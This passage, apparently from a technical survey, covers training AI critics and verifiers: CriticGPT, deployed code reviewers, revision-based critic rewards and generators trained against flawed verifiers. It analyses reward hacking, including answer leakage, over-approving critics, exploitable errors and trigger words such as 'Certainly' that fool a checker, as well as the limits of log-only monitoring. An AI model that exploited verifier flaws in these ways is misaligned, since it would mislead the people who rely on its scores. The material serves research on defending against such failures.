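Critiques also caught faults that a simple score missed. McAleese and colleagues trained classifiers to predict whether someone had tampered with code. In the tenth of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics caught the inserted bug around 54% of the time. On summaries, however, Saunders and colleagues had earlier found that a model's score picked the better answer more reliably than its critiques did.

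In one failed experiment, contractors had 20 minutes to decide, without running the code, which of two solutions to a hard programming-contest problem passed the tests. The critic, an early version without search, did not help them significantly. The team had sampled many solutions to find a correct one but only one critique per solution, and it suspects this imbalance left the critic too weak to spot the remaining bugs.

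### Searching for a longer critique

Reinforcement learning left CriticGPT with one fixed balance between completeness and false claims. To vary it without retraining, the team added a search at the time of use, called Force Sampling Beam Search:

1. The system makes the critic begin by quoting a passage from the answer, and samples four continuations.
2. The reward model scores them, and the system keeps the best two.
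3. It removes the end of each, makes the critic quote another passage, and again samples four continuations of each.
4. After four rounds there are 4 + 3 × 8 = 28 candidate critiques. The system returns the one with the highest value of

reward score + b × number of highlighted passages

The bonus b sets how much reward score the system will give up for one more highlighted passage. Suppose three candidate critiques have two, four and six highlights, and the reward model scores them 2.0, 1.7 and 1.0. With b = 0.1, adding the bonus for each highlight gives totals of 2.2, 2.1 and 1.6, so the two-highlight critique wins. With b = 0.2 the four-highlight critique wins (2.5), and with b = 0.5 the six-highlight critique wins (4.0). False claims still lower the reward score, so padding has to be plausible enough to keep that score high.

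The team tried four values of b, which gave CriticGPT an average of two, three, four or five highlights, and used the setting that averaged four for most results. Larger bonuses made the critiques more comprehensive but also added more false claims. McAleese and colleagues say they don't know which setting is best for training a generator on the resulting human ratings. Finding out would have meant collecting new ratings and training a generator at each setting, which was too expensive.

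### What the planted bugs leave out

McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that inserted bugs are quite different from the errors models make naturally. On average, the inserted bugs were more severe and harder to catch than the natural errors in the test set. Before the search was added, CriticGPT had learned not to report many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. A reward can create this kind of blind spot because a contractor can reward the critic for finding a race condition only if someone planted or noticed one.

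McAleese and colleagues suggest training models to insert more natural-looking bugs, which is similar to the adversarial games used to train later critics. Planted bugs are also useful for auditing a finished critic. The paper lists other limits. The programs were short and single-file, and the team didn't study bugs spread across many lines. The rate of false claims remained high in absolute terms. A critic might also give human raters a new, consistent bias, which a generator trained on their ratings could then learn to exploit.

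### What deployed reviewers report

The companies that deployed code reviewers in 2025 and 2026 mostly favoured precision in the comments developers see. In December 2025, Trębacz and colleagues wrote that they considered CriticGPT unsuitable for deployment and had accepted modestly lower recall in their own reviewer to keep developers' trust. Their reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests (proposed sets of code changes) written entirely by OpenAI's Codex agent. Instructions can make the reviewer report only the most critical and certain faults, or share as many findings as possible. Trębacz and colleagues also worry that teams will take a clean review as a guarantee, which seems a particular risk with a reviewer designed to hold back doubtful findings.

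GitHub aimed for thoroughness when it began building Copilot code review in 2024. By March 2026, according to GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*, its principle had become "Silence is better than noise", and Copilot made no comment in 29% of its reviews.

Cursor, which makes a code editor, first used voting to improve precision. *Building a better Bugbot* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a reviewer that read each change eight times, with the parts in a different order each time, and discarded any bug that only one pass had found. A validator model then removed more false alarms. Suppose each pass independently has a 30% chance of finding a particular real bug and a 5% chance of making a particular false claim. Reporting everything would include the real bug 94% of the time and the false claim 34% of the time. Requiring at least two passes to agree would cut these to 74% and 6%.

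Cursor later replaced the fixed passes with an agent that decides where to look. The agent was too cautious, so the developers wrote prompts that encouraged it to flag anything suspicious. Between July 2025 and January 2026, the share of reported bugs that code authors fixed before merging rose from 52% to over 70%, while the number of reported bugs per review rose from 0.4 to 0.7. Lowering the threshold for reporting a bug would normally increase the number of reports but reduce the share that get fixed. Since both rose, the reviewer probably became better at finding bugs, unless code authors simply became more willing to accept its comments.

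Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* introduced a system in March 2026 that separates the two aims. A team of agents searches for bugs in parallel, then checks the findings to filter out false alarms. On changes of over 1,000 lines, 84% of reviews reported issues, with an average of 7.5. On changes of under 50 lines, 31% did, with an average of 0.5. Anthropic reports that its engineers marked less than 1% of findings as incorrect, but the true share of false alarms could be higher because an engineer can ignore a wrong finding without marking it.

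According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8*, a model told to "be conservative" may investigate the code just as thoroughly, find a bug, and then leave it out because it falls below the stated bar. The instruction acts like a high penalty for each false claim, and it can lower measured recall even when the model has become better at finding bugs. Anthropic therefore recommends asking for every finding, with a confidence level and a severity, and filtering in a separate step. *Prompting Claude Opus 5* repeats this advice for a later model.

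The underlying models differ widely in how they trade precision against recall. CodeRabbit, a company that sells a review tool, found in 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol caught 69.7% of known issues but that only 31.6% of its comments were worth keeping. Opus 5 at a high effort setting produced the cleanest comments and the lowest coverage of any Opus configuration the company had tested. *OpenCodeReview* (2026) tested its own review agent against Claude Code on a different benchmark and obtained much lower figures. Its agent reached a precision of 25–38% and a recall of 12–20%, while two Claude Code configurations reached a precision of 7–8% and a recall of 23–29%. The two sets of figures are so far apart that precision and recall should not be compared across benchmarks.

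### Counting the comments that developers act on

Most figures for deployed reviewers are based on what developers do after a comment, because no complete list of the real faults exists. Three comparisons of the same products give quite different results.

The first comparison, in Zhao's *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules*, used a language model to judge whether code authors had addressed each comment by the time they merged the change. Zhao wrote for Cursor, whose product came first. The second, *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026), an academic study of 54,713 comments in 341 Python repositories, counted the comment threads that developers had marked as resolved. The third, *CodeReviewBench* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026), also used a language model as judge but excluded pull requests with no human activity after the review, which were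 more than half of the total. Most of its team works for Martian, which runs the benchmark, but one member works for Greptile and another for Augment, and the benchmark evaluates both companies' tools.

| Comparison | Cursor | Copilot | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao | 78% | 47% | 45% |
| Cynthia and colleagues | 67% | 73% | 55% |
| *CodeReviewBench* | 69% | Not in the top five | 66% |

Copilot trails Cursor by 31 points in one comparison and leads it by six in another. The two comparisons cover different periods and repositories. They also define success differently, since a developer can mark a thread as resolved without changing any code.

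Zhao treats every comment that the author didn't address as a false positive. Cynthia and colleagues' results suggest that this is too harsh. In the 470 discussions of unresolved comments they read, developers had accepted the suggestion in 114 and explained that the code was written that way on purpose in another 112. The suggestion was incorrect in only 67. But developers had replied to only about 7% of all unresolved comments, so the reasons for ignoring the rest are unknown. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a study of how developers cope with AI review, 32% blamed incorrect feedback on a lack of implicit project knowledge, and 55% gave the AI reviewer instructions specific to their repository or team.

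Recall is harder to measure. The best recall in *CodeReviewBench* was 49.9%, for CodeRabbit, while the best precision was 75.5%, for Cubic. But *CodeReviewBench* defines recall as the share of developer-fixed issues that the tool had also raised, so it doesn't count bugs that both missed. Zhang and colleagues also scored tools on 50 pull requests for which experts had listed 136 issues, but that list was incomplete too. It left out 41 concerns that were each raised by at least three independent tools. Six of the listed issues weren't found by any of 20 tools.

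The choice of issue list can change whether a tool appears to favour precision over recall. If each comment matches at most one issue, precision divided by recall equals the number of issues on the list divided by the number of comments. Zhang and colleagues found that this ratio averaged 1.53 when the list was what developers fixed and 0.78 when it was what experts had written down. The same kind of reviewer therefore appears cautious about commenting when scored against developers' fixes, and slightly too ready to comment when scored against an expert's list.

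Developers' responses can also be used to train critics. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to prefer comments that developers had acted on over ones they had ignored. When trained on whole pull requests, the model beat the version without fine-tuning by 3.3 points on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. It beat a model trained with the labels swapped by at least six points, so the labels carry some information about which comments are useful.

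Optimising hard for accepted comments would again raise the problem of which comments the reward favours. Zhang and colleagues list flooding reviews with low-effort suggestions as one way to game their benchmark, and Cynthia and colleagues' data suggest what such comments might look like. The best predictor that a developer would act on a comment was a ready-made code suggestion, while developers acted less often on long and complex comments. Documentation accounted for 20% of Copilot's resolved comments and functional defects for 18%, whereas about 88% of Cursor's and Codex's concerned functional defects. Unless the reward takes severity into account, a critic would be rewarded as much for correcting a spelling mistake in the documentation as for finding a security hole, and the spelling mistake is easier to find and its correction easier to accept.

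## Rewarding a critic for better revised answers

A developer may accept a comment that does little for the code. When a task has an answer key or a test suite, a trainer can check whether acting on the critique improves the work. The revision bonus that Yang and colleagues added to their verdict reward used this idea, and other teams have made it central to the critic's training. The loop has four steps:

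1. The generator answers a question.
2. The critic reads the question and the answer, then writes a critique that includes a verdict.
3. The generator reads the critique and writes a revised answer.
4. A program checks the revised answer, and the critic's reward depends on the result.

The generator's weights usually stay fixed, so only the critic learns. Nobody has to rate critiques or list the real faults, and a false claim is rewarded only if it somehow helps the generator. However, the reward depends on how the generator responds, and it may fail to use a sound critique or may fix its answer for unrelated reasons.

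### Three rewards and how they fail

*Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared three such rewards in preliminary experiments with Qwen2.5-3B on GSM8K, the grade-school math problems from Cobbe and colleagues' work on verifiers.

| Reward | Wrong answer repaired | Right answer kept | Right answer overturned | Wrong answer left wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revision reward | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
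| Change reward | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Correction reward | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

The revision and change rewards produced conservative critics. The generator overturned fewer right answers, but it also left many errors uncorrected. The correction reward produced an aggressive critic, with which the generator fixed more errors but still overturned right answers. Each reward made the critic better at judging either right answers or wrong ones, and worse at judging the other kind.

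The revision and change rewards look different, but they have the same expected gradient. (This derivation and the calculations in the next part are not from the paper.) Policy-gradient training moves the critic's weights in the direction

E[r · ∇ log π(c | x, y)]

where r is the reward and π(c | x, y) is the probability that the critic writes critique c about answer y to question x. The change reward is the revision reward minus b, where b is 1 if the original answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. The generator wrote that answer before the critic began, so b is the same for every possible critique of it. Its contribution to the expected gradient is

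b · Σ π(c | x, y) ∇ log π(c | x, y) = b · ∇ Σ π(c | x, y) = b · ∇1 = 0

because the probabilities of all possible critiques always add up to 1. The two rewards can differ only in how noisy the updates are. If a GRPO group contains several critiques of the same answer, even that difference disappears, since subtracting b from every reward leaves the advantages unchanged. A penalty of −1 for overturning a right answer therefore deters the critic no more than a reward of 0.

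### When it pays to advise a revision

The correction reward changes the critic's incentives. Suppose, using invented rates, that a generator told to revise fixes a wrong answer 40% of the time and keeps a right one 50% of the time. If the critic approves the answer, the generator leaves it unchanged. Let p be the critic's probability that the original answer is right.

| Critic's advice | Expected revision reward | Expected correction reward |
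|---|---|---|
| Keep the answer | p | 0.2p |
| Revise it | 0.5p + 0.4(1 − p) | 0.1p + 0.4(1 − p) |

Under the revision reward, the critic gets a higher average reward by advising a revision unless it is over 44% sure that the answer is correct. Under the correction reward, that threshold is 80%. If the critic is 70% sure, the correction reward averages 0.19 for "revise" and 0.14 for "keep", although revising cuts the chance of a correct final answer from 70% to 47%.

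These thresholds could explain both failures. In the main experiments, the 3-billion-parameter generator answered 66% of the GSM8K test questions correctly without a critic. A critic that couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones would put p at about 66% for every answer. Under the revision reward, it would approve every answer because 66% is above the 44% threshold. Under the correction reward, it would attack every answer because 66% is below the 80% threshold.

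The 44% threshold maximizes final accuracy, because the revision reward is the accuracy of the final answer. The difficulty probably arises while the critic is learning. If its early advice is poor and the generator repairs only 10% of wrong answers, the threshold falls to 17%. The critic then earns the most reward by approving even an answer to which it assigns an 80% chance of being wrong. A critic that has settled into approving everything rarely gets feedback on which objections would have helped.

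### Training the verdict first

Xi and colleagues responded by splitting training into two stages of 500 steps. In the first stage, the critic earns a reward only for correct verdicts on the original answers. In the second stage, its reward is

(1 if the revised answer is right) + β₁ × (1 if the verdict is right)

and a KL penalty keeps it close to the first-stage critic. The paper gives β₁ as 0.2 in the main text and 0.9 in an appendix. Either value moves the threshold towards 50%. With the 10% repair rate, it rises from 17% to 30% or 42%, so the critic has more reason to flag errors that the generator can't yet fix.

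With Qwen2.5-7B as both generator and critic, accuracy on MATH rose from 45.7% without a critic to 58.4% after one critique and revision. The average gain was 9.0 points across the three maths datasets used in training and 5.7 points across two other datasets. But a critic trained with GRPO on revised answers alone gained 5.1 points on the three training datasets, so the two-stage method added about 3.9. Extra sampling does not seem to explain the result on MATH, because a majority vote over 12 answers from a generator trained directly by reinforcement learning scored slightly lower, at 56.8%.

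Removing parts of the method from the 3-billion-parameter version had modest effects. Accuracy on MATH fell from 48.6% to 47.6% without the first stage, and to 47.3% without the second stage's verdict reward and KL penalty. Replacing the revision reward with the change reward in the second stage lowered accuracy by 0.4 points on MATH and 2.8 points on AQuA, a multiple-choice algebra test. Xi and colleagues suggest this is because the revision reward matches the test measure more closely. But the two rewards have the same expected gradient, so chance is a more likely explanation.

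The verdicts were much less reliable on TheoremQA, which covers mathematics, physics, engineering and finance and was not part of the training data. With a stronger reasoning model as the generator, 21.6% of first answers were right, so a critic could score 21.6% on verdicts by approving every answer and 78.4% by rejecting every answer. The comparison critics scored between 21% and 24%, so they must have approved at least two-thirds of the wrong answers, and probably nearly all of them. The Critique-RL critic scored 51.1%, still well below the score for rejecting every answer.

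Accuracy on TheoremQA still rose by 7.4 to 8.1 points with the comparison critics, compared with 8.8 with Critique-RL. Much of this gain may have come from giving the generator a second attempt, but the revision reward would credit it to the critic.

### Other ways to reward a revision

In *RefCritic*, Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) also found that accurate verdicts did not guarantee helpful critiques. They fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter critic, based on a distilled DeepSeek reasoning model, on examples from a larger model. It correctly judged 78.9% of answers to the 2025 AIME, a school mathematics competition. Its critiques raised the generator's accuracy from 49.2% to only 51.4%, while critiques from the model before fine-tuning raised it to 52.1%.

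Their reinforcement learning gives the critic a reward of 1 for a correct verdict. If the critic correctly flags a wrong answer, it also receives the fraction of eight revisions that are right. Revisions add nothing to the reward if the verdict was wrong or the original answer was right. The table compares this reward with the others, still assuming that the generator keeps half of its right answers when told to revise. Each figure is the confidence in the original answer below which flagging it gives the critic a higher expected reward than accepting it.

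| Reward | 10% of wrong answers repaired | 40% repaired | 70% repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revision reward | 17% | 44% | 58% |
| Correction reward | 50% | 80% | 88% |
| Critique-RL, second stage, β₁ = 0.2 | 30% | 46% | 56% |
| Critique-RL, second stage, β₁ = 0.9 | 42% | 48% | 53% |
| RefCritic | 52% | 58% | 63% |

The revision reward requires 64 revisions per answer, eight for each of eight critiques, so Tang and colleagues trained on verdicts alone for 600 steps and added the revision reward only for the last 300. With Qwen2.5-14B, accuracy on the 2025 AIME rose from 14.4% to 21.2%. Another 300 steps of verdict-only training would have brought it to 19.6%, so the revision reward added 1.6 points. It added 1.3 and 2.1 points on two other competition sets. With the distilled DeepSeek model, the last 300 steps added 1.2 points on the 2025 AIME but slightly lowered accuracy on the other two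 sets.

In programming, a test suite can check the revision. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes CTRL, which trains a 32-billion-parameter critic to help a fixed generator pass its tests. The team first ran each program and gave the results to the model, which used them to write a critique. They then fine-tuned the critic to produce those critiques without seeing the test results. This stage supplied most of the improvement in the critic's verdicts, much as the first stage does in Critique-RL. Finally, they trained the critic with GRPO, giving a reward of 1 if the revised program passed every test.

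On CodeContests, a set of competition problems, the generator solved 7.9% on its first attempt, 11.8% after one critique and 16.2% after five rounds. The fine-tuned critic had led the generator to break about 38% of its correct programs, and reinforcement learning reduced this to about 11%. The revision reward was less likely to produce an over-approving critic here, because most programs were wrong and approving everything would have earned little. With GPT-4o as the generator, the trained critic helped more than its untrained version on CodeContests but less on LiveCodeBench, where GPT-4o solved 33.4% after one revision with the trained critic and 35.4% with the untrained one.

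Dialogue and summaries may have no right answer to check against. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (Yu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) presents RCO, which rewards a critique by comparing answers before and after revision. The generator writes five revisions, and a 72-billion-parameter judge model compares each with the original, in both orders. The critique's reward is the share of comparisons that the revision wins, with ties counting as half.

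If the critic approves a good answer and the generator leaves it unchanged, the judge should declare a tie, which gives the critic a reward of 0.5. Suggesting a change therefore has a higher expected reward whenever the judge is more likely than not to prefer the revised answer. The critic gets no extra reward for recognising that an answer is already right, and the scheme could encourage advice that makes answers look more impressive to the judge.

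The accuracy results suggest that the critics learned more than this. Before revision, a group of Llama generators answered 42.1% of GSM8K questions correctly. Accuracy rose to 58.1% with critiques from an untrained 8-billion-parameter Llama critic, and to 71.0% once that critic had RCO training. Yu and colleagues also trained a critic on the judge's direct preferences between critiques. In a human evaluation of 200 responses, people preferred its critiques to those of two untrained critics, but the revisions based on them were about as good as those based on the untrained critics' critiques. Rewarding critiques that sound good is therefore a poor substitute for checking whether they improve the generator's answers.

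### When the critic supplies the answer

A critic can earn the revision reward without identifying the error. Suppose the generator makes only the slip in step 3 of the fraction problem and answers 7. A useful critique would point out that the 2 must also multiply the 7. But the critic could write "Incorrect. The numerator is 14", and the generator could copy the answer. Both critiques earn the full revision reward, and under Critique-RL and RefCritic they also earn the reward for a correct verdict.

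This shortcut, called answer leakage, turns the critic into a second problem-solver. That may be acceptable if only the final answer matters, but it is less useful to a person who wants to know what went wrong. It also fails on problems the critic can't solve, even if the critic could have spotted a faulty step.

Tang and colleagues list answer leakage as a known problem and use rules to remove critiques at risk of it from their fine-tuning data. The prompt in CTRL forbids direct solutions. However, neither reward penalizes leaks, so reinforcement learning could reintroduce them.

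Some published checks bear on the problem indirectly. Xi and colleagues had GPT-4o grade 600 critiques that had led to a successful repair, using the correct solutions as a reference. It rated 93.3% as high-quality. In 3.8% of cases the critic's verdict was wrong, meaning the generator repaired an answer the critic had approved. These figures measure how often poor critiques were rewarded, but not how often a critique gave away the answer.

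RefCritic also improved on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a solution. The Qwen2.5-14B critic scored 68.0, compared with 49.7 for the untrained model. Supplying the final answer wouldn't help on that test, so the critic learned something about locating errors. But most of its reinforcement learning used the verdict reward alone, so the revision reward may have contributed little to the improvement.

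A critic can also prompt a fresh attempt without leaking an answer. The instructions for writing CTRL's fine-tuning examples recommended a short request to start again when a program failed every test. Xie and colleagues publish a critique of a program that should count substrings meeting either of two conditions, but counts those meeting both twice. The critique mentions the overlap, but also wrongly claims that the program fails to consider every substring and recommends checking them all with nested loops. A generator could follow this advice and pass the tests without learning that it only had to subtract the overlap. Such rewrites can run slowly, and the share of LiveCodeBench programs that timed out rose from 10.5% to 16.6% with CTRL's critiques.

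Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, add a check on the critique itself. They use a weak model's critiques to train a stronger generator, and they keep a critique only if it passes both of these tests:

- The strong model's revised answer is correct.
- The critique is relevant to the original answer and useful as guidance for revising it.

The second test, for relevance, was added because a correct revision may follow a critique that was vague, irrelevant or "not actually responsible for the improvement". The first test doesn't require the original answer to be wrong, so an empty critique of a right answer can pass it. The second test should catch many such cases, but a critique that supplies the right answer might well count as relevant and useful, so excluding such critiques would need an explicit rule.

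The strong model then learns from the critiques that remain. A frozen copy of that model reads the critique and assigns probabilities to the tokens of the original answer, and the model being trained learns to match those probabilities without seeing the critique. This makes leakage more harmful, since the frozen copy may assign the right answer a higher probability only because the critique contained it. The weak critic is not trained.

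Two control experiments would help separate these effects. One would replace the critique with a plain request to try again, to show how much a second attempt helps by itself. The other would delete any final answer from the critique before the generator reads it. If most of the gain disappeared, the critic had mainly been supplying answers.

### Training the generator to weigh criticism

The value of a critique also depends on the generator. If the generator accepts every objection, each mistaken one can turn a right answer into a wrong one. In *ReCrit*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) train the generator to decide when to change its answer. The training system randomly picks a template for opposing the answer, supporting it or neutrally requesting a check. Some objections are therefore to right answers, and the tone of the criticism is unrelated to whether the answer is correct.

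The generator receives a reward of 1.0 for repairing a wrong answer, 0.6 for keeping a right one, -0.1 for remaining wrong and -1.0 for abandoning a right answer. A right second answer therefore earns 1.6 more than a wrong one if the first answer was right, and 1.1 more if the first was wrong. As with the change reward, the rest of the reward is a constant that the second response can't affect. In expectation, this is close to rewarding a correct final answer, with about 1.45 times as much weight on cases where the first answer was right.

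The reward also creates an incentive to make a deliberate mistake and then fix it, which earns 1.0 instead of 0.6. Xu and colleagues limit this by concentrating the updates on the response to criticism. Their results show no clear sign of the exploit. First-answer accuracy fell by up to three points with Qwen3.5-4B but stayed the same or rose with Qwen3.5-9B.

On three science benchmarks, average accuracy after criticism rose from 38.2% to 51.5% for the smaller model and from 45.4% to 55.6% for the larger one. But at both sizes, the complete system changed more right answers to wrong ones than the untrained model did on every benchmark. On the biomedical benchmark, the smaller model did this on 7.0% of questions, up from 1.2%. The 7.0% amounted to more than a quarter of the questions it had first answered correctly. Its average accuracy still rose because it corrected even more wrong answers.

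Much of this seems to come from an additional model that reads the candidate answers, reasons briefly and chooses the final one. Without it, training the 9-billion-parameter generator reduced the share of questions with an overturned right answer from 2.7% to 1.7%, and increased repairs from 2.8% to 8.1%. Adding the model raised these shares to 4.6% and 13.5%. Training therefore made the generator somewhat better at resisting unfounded objections, but the additional model more than cancelled that improvement.

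Rewarding only the final answer left the larger model's accuracy at 45.0%, while the basic form of the four-way reward raised it to 50.1%. This gap is surprisingly large, since the two rewards should affect the second response in similar ways. Xu and colleagues attribute it to a wider spread of rewards within each group of samples. But part of that spread comes from whether the first answer was right, which the second response can't change. The way training normalised the rewards, or the weight it gave to the first answer, may also have contributed.

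The templates are also an easier test than a learned critic would be, because they challenge an answer without giving a false argument against it. A critic that invents a specific algebra error gives the generator a claim to check, but also a plausible reason to abandon a correct answer.

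## Training a generator against a fixed verifier

When a generator trains on the scores of a fixed verifier, the generator changes with every update, but the verifier keeps the flaws it started with. A flaw that affected one output in a hundred can therefore come to affect most of them. (Retraining the verifier alongside the generator changes this, but creates problems of its own.)

### How a rare false acceptance takes over

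Suppose a generator responds to a type of problem in one of three ways. The figures are invented, and the calculations in this section do not come from any source.

| Behaviour | Starting share | How often the verifier accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 50% | 90% |
| Plain error | 49% | 10% |
| Exploitable error | 1% | 100% |

The exploitable error could be an unjustified step of a kind that the verifier never questions. Replicator dynamics, a model borrowed from evolutionary biology, gives a simple picture of how training changes the shares. Each behaviour grows or shrinks according to how its reward compares with the average:

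dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ · (rᵢ − r̄)

Here xᵢ is a behaviour's share, rᵢ is its average reward (how often the verifier accepts it), and r̄ is the average reward over all behaviours. It follows that the log of the ratio between any two shares changes at a constant rate, which equals the difference in their rewards:

log(xᵢ/xⱼ) at time t = log(xᵢ/xⱼ) at the start + (rᵢ − rⱼ) · t

Correct answers gain on plain errors at a rate of 0.8, while the exploitable error gains on correct answers at a rate of only 0.1. Correct answers therefore displace plain errors before the exploitable error displaces correct answers.

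| Time | Correct | Plain error | Exploitable error | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 49% | 1% | 0.51 |
| 5 | 95% | 2% | 3% | 0.89 |
| 20 | 87% | 0% | 13% | 0.91 |
| 39 | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0.95 |
| 60 | 11% | 0% | 89% | 0.99 |

Correctness peaks at about 96% near time 6.6 and then declines, but the average reward never falls, because in this model it rises at a rate equal to the variance of the reward across behaviours, which can't be negative. A developer who watched only the reward would see rapid progress followed by slow progress. Making the exploitable error a hundred times rarer at the start would only postpone the problem, since the error would still become as common as correct answers at about time 85.

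The verifier's measured quality also changes, although its weights do not. If c is the share of correct answers, then

dc/dt = c · (1 − c) · (TPR − FPR)

The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. At the start, TPR is 90% and FPR is about 12%, so the verifier looks decent. As plain errors disappear, the exploitable error makes up a growing share of the wrong answers. FPR passes 90% at time 6.6, exactly when correctness peaks, and then approaches 100%.

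A KL penalty has the same effect as stopping training early. The mix of behaviours that maximises reward minus β times the KL term is the replicator mix at time 1/β. A β of 0.15 would stop this generator near its peak correctness, while a β of 0.026 would let correctness fall back to about 50%. A developer would need to measure correctness to find a good value of β.

The model leaves out sampling. If the trainer samples eight answers to a problem, an error with a 1% probability appears in about 8% of groups, and an error that never appears earns no reward. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) makes the same point about faulty answer keys, which reinforce a wrong answer during training only if the generator can produce it.

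### When reward rises and correctness falls

The exploitable error wins because the verifier accepts it more often than a correct answer. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, show that correctness can fall even without this advantage. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, meaning rewards from an automatic check.) They assume a verifier that accepts every correct answer along with some wrong ones. If p is the share of outputs it accepts and q is the share of those that are wrong, the share of correct outputs is p(1 − q), which changes at the rate

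(1 − q) · dp/dt − p · dq/dt

The first term is the correctness gained as the verifier accepts more outputs, and the second is the correctness lost as a larger share of accepted outputs is wrong. The average reward is p, so when p rises but the second term is larger than the first, reward rises while correctness falls. For example, if p rises from 80% to 85% while q rises from 10% to 20%, correctness drops from 72% to 68%.

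Whether q grows depends on how the generator's weights connect the different kinds of output. Let s_G, s_H and s_N be the gradients of the log-probability of correct answers, accepted errors and rejected answers. Each gives the direction in which a small change to the weights most increases that group's log-probability. The accepted errors' share grows if

(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q · ‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

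The first term, leakage, is positive when the changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour accepted errors over correct answers. Moya and colleagues call the second term hack bias. It arises because accepted errors contribute to the update in proportion to their share, so their share can grow faster as it increases.

A simple example (not from the paper) shows why leakage matters. Suppose the generator has only three possible outputs, one of each kind, and each has its own adjustable score. Leakage is then −1 and hack bias is 2q, so errors grow as a share of accepted outputs only if they already make up more than half of them. A neural network uses the same weights for many outputs, which can increase leakage and allow a less common error to spread. In a small simulation by Moya and colleagues, reward and correctness both improved when errors initially made up 10% of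 accepted outputs. When errors started at 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout.

### What audits add to the training record

Moya and colleagues prove that a developer can't be sure of detecting accepted wrong answers from the training log alone. Two versions of a task can get identical verdicts from the verifier even though every accepted answer is right in one and some are wrong in the other. Training runs the same way in both, so a monitor that uses only the log would raise an alarm equally often in each. For the same reason, no correction based on the log alone, including a KL penalty, can guarantee fewer accepted errors without sacrificing correct answers. These results don't rule out a monitor with outside knowledge, such as a mathematician who reads the accepted proofs.

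Their remedy uses audits, which are trusted labels for some of the outputs that the verifier accepted:

1. Label a sample of accepted outputs as correct or wrong.
2. Find the change to the weights that most reduces the probability of the audited errors.
3. Remove any part of that change that would alter the overall acceptance rate.
4. Add the remainder to the ordinary update, scaled by a chosen strength λ.

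Because the verifier accepts every correct answer and step 3 does not change the acceptance rate, any probability the correction removes from accepted errors must go to correct answers. The guarantee requires audits that cover all the accepted errors and a λ large enough to outweigh the verifier's push towards those errors. It also fails if the verifier sometimes rejects correct answers, since the generator may stop producing the rejected ones.

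Moya and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2-0.5B, a very small language model, with five random seeds. The model had to replace a series of digits according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two. Each prompt included a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning. After 20 rounds of GRPO without the correction, the verifier accepted 99.4% of answers to test prompts, but 2.2% were correct. With the correction, 97.2% were correct if the team audited every accepted answer, and 95.2% if it audited a quarter of them.

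The problem and the remedy were unusually clear in this test. The team had first fine-tuned the model on equal numbers of correct answers and copied hints, so the exploit was already common. The accepted errors were also all similar, so a quarter of them would contain plenty of examples. A verifier with hundreds of unrelated weaknesses would probably need far more auditing.

### Why random errors do less harm

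Several studies have found that training tolerates many wrong verdicts. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP, a set of basic Python problems with three unit tests each. Each time a problem came up, there was a fixed probability that they would invert every test result for the whole group of sampled programs. The model's average score late in training was within one point of the noise-free result (89.0%) for noise rates up to 20%, and two points below it at 30%. Performance dropped substantially at 40% and above. The validation set had only 90 problems, and at 20% noise the 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

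The reason is that these errors average out. Inverting every result in a group reverses the sign of every advantage, A. If this happens with probability p, the expected advantage is

(1 − p) · A + p · (−A) = (1 − 2p) · A

At 20% noise, the average update keeps the right direction and 60% of its original strength. Inverting the results of individual programs does more damage because it changes which programs look best within a group. At 10% noise, Plesner and colleagues got a best score of 86.4% over two runs with this method, compared with 89.1% when they inverted whole groups.

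*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) models training under such noise and finds a sharp change where TPR − FPR crosses zero. The generator learns if the difference is positive and gets worse if it is negative. The same difference determined whether correctness rose or fell in the replicator example. Random errors are equally likely on all wrong answers, so the difference stays constant however the generator changes. Systematic errors depend on an answer's content, so the generator can learn to trigger them, and an initially positive difference may become negative.

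In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared the two directly. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B on sums with several decimal numbers and introduced errors into an otherwise perfect checker.

| Error added to the checker | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random errors, at rates of 20% or 50% | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Rejects every answer written in English | Much slower learning |
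| Accepts any answer close to the right one | Levels off too early |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Levels off too early |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Collapses to near zero |

The English-language rule rejected almost everything at first, but the generators could learn to avoid it, as Qwen did by answering in Chinese. The two keywords had different effects because each led to a different style of answer. Answers beginning with "Certainly" still contained mostly sound arithmetic. With "python" as the keyword, the model wrote code that it couldn't run and made up the output.

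The checker's initial error rate poorly predicted how much it would harm training. In experiments by Egashira and colleagues, a checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer began with fewer false acceptances but led to worse training. Using the perfect checker once every ten steps largely restored learning in the cases that had levelled off, while the collapsing case needed it every second step. Even then, the generator usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct work.

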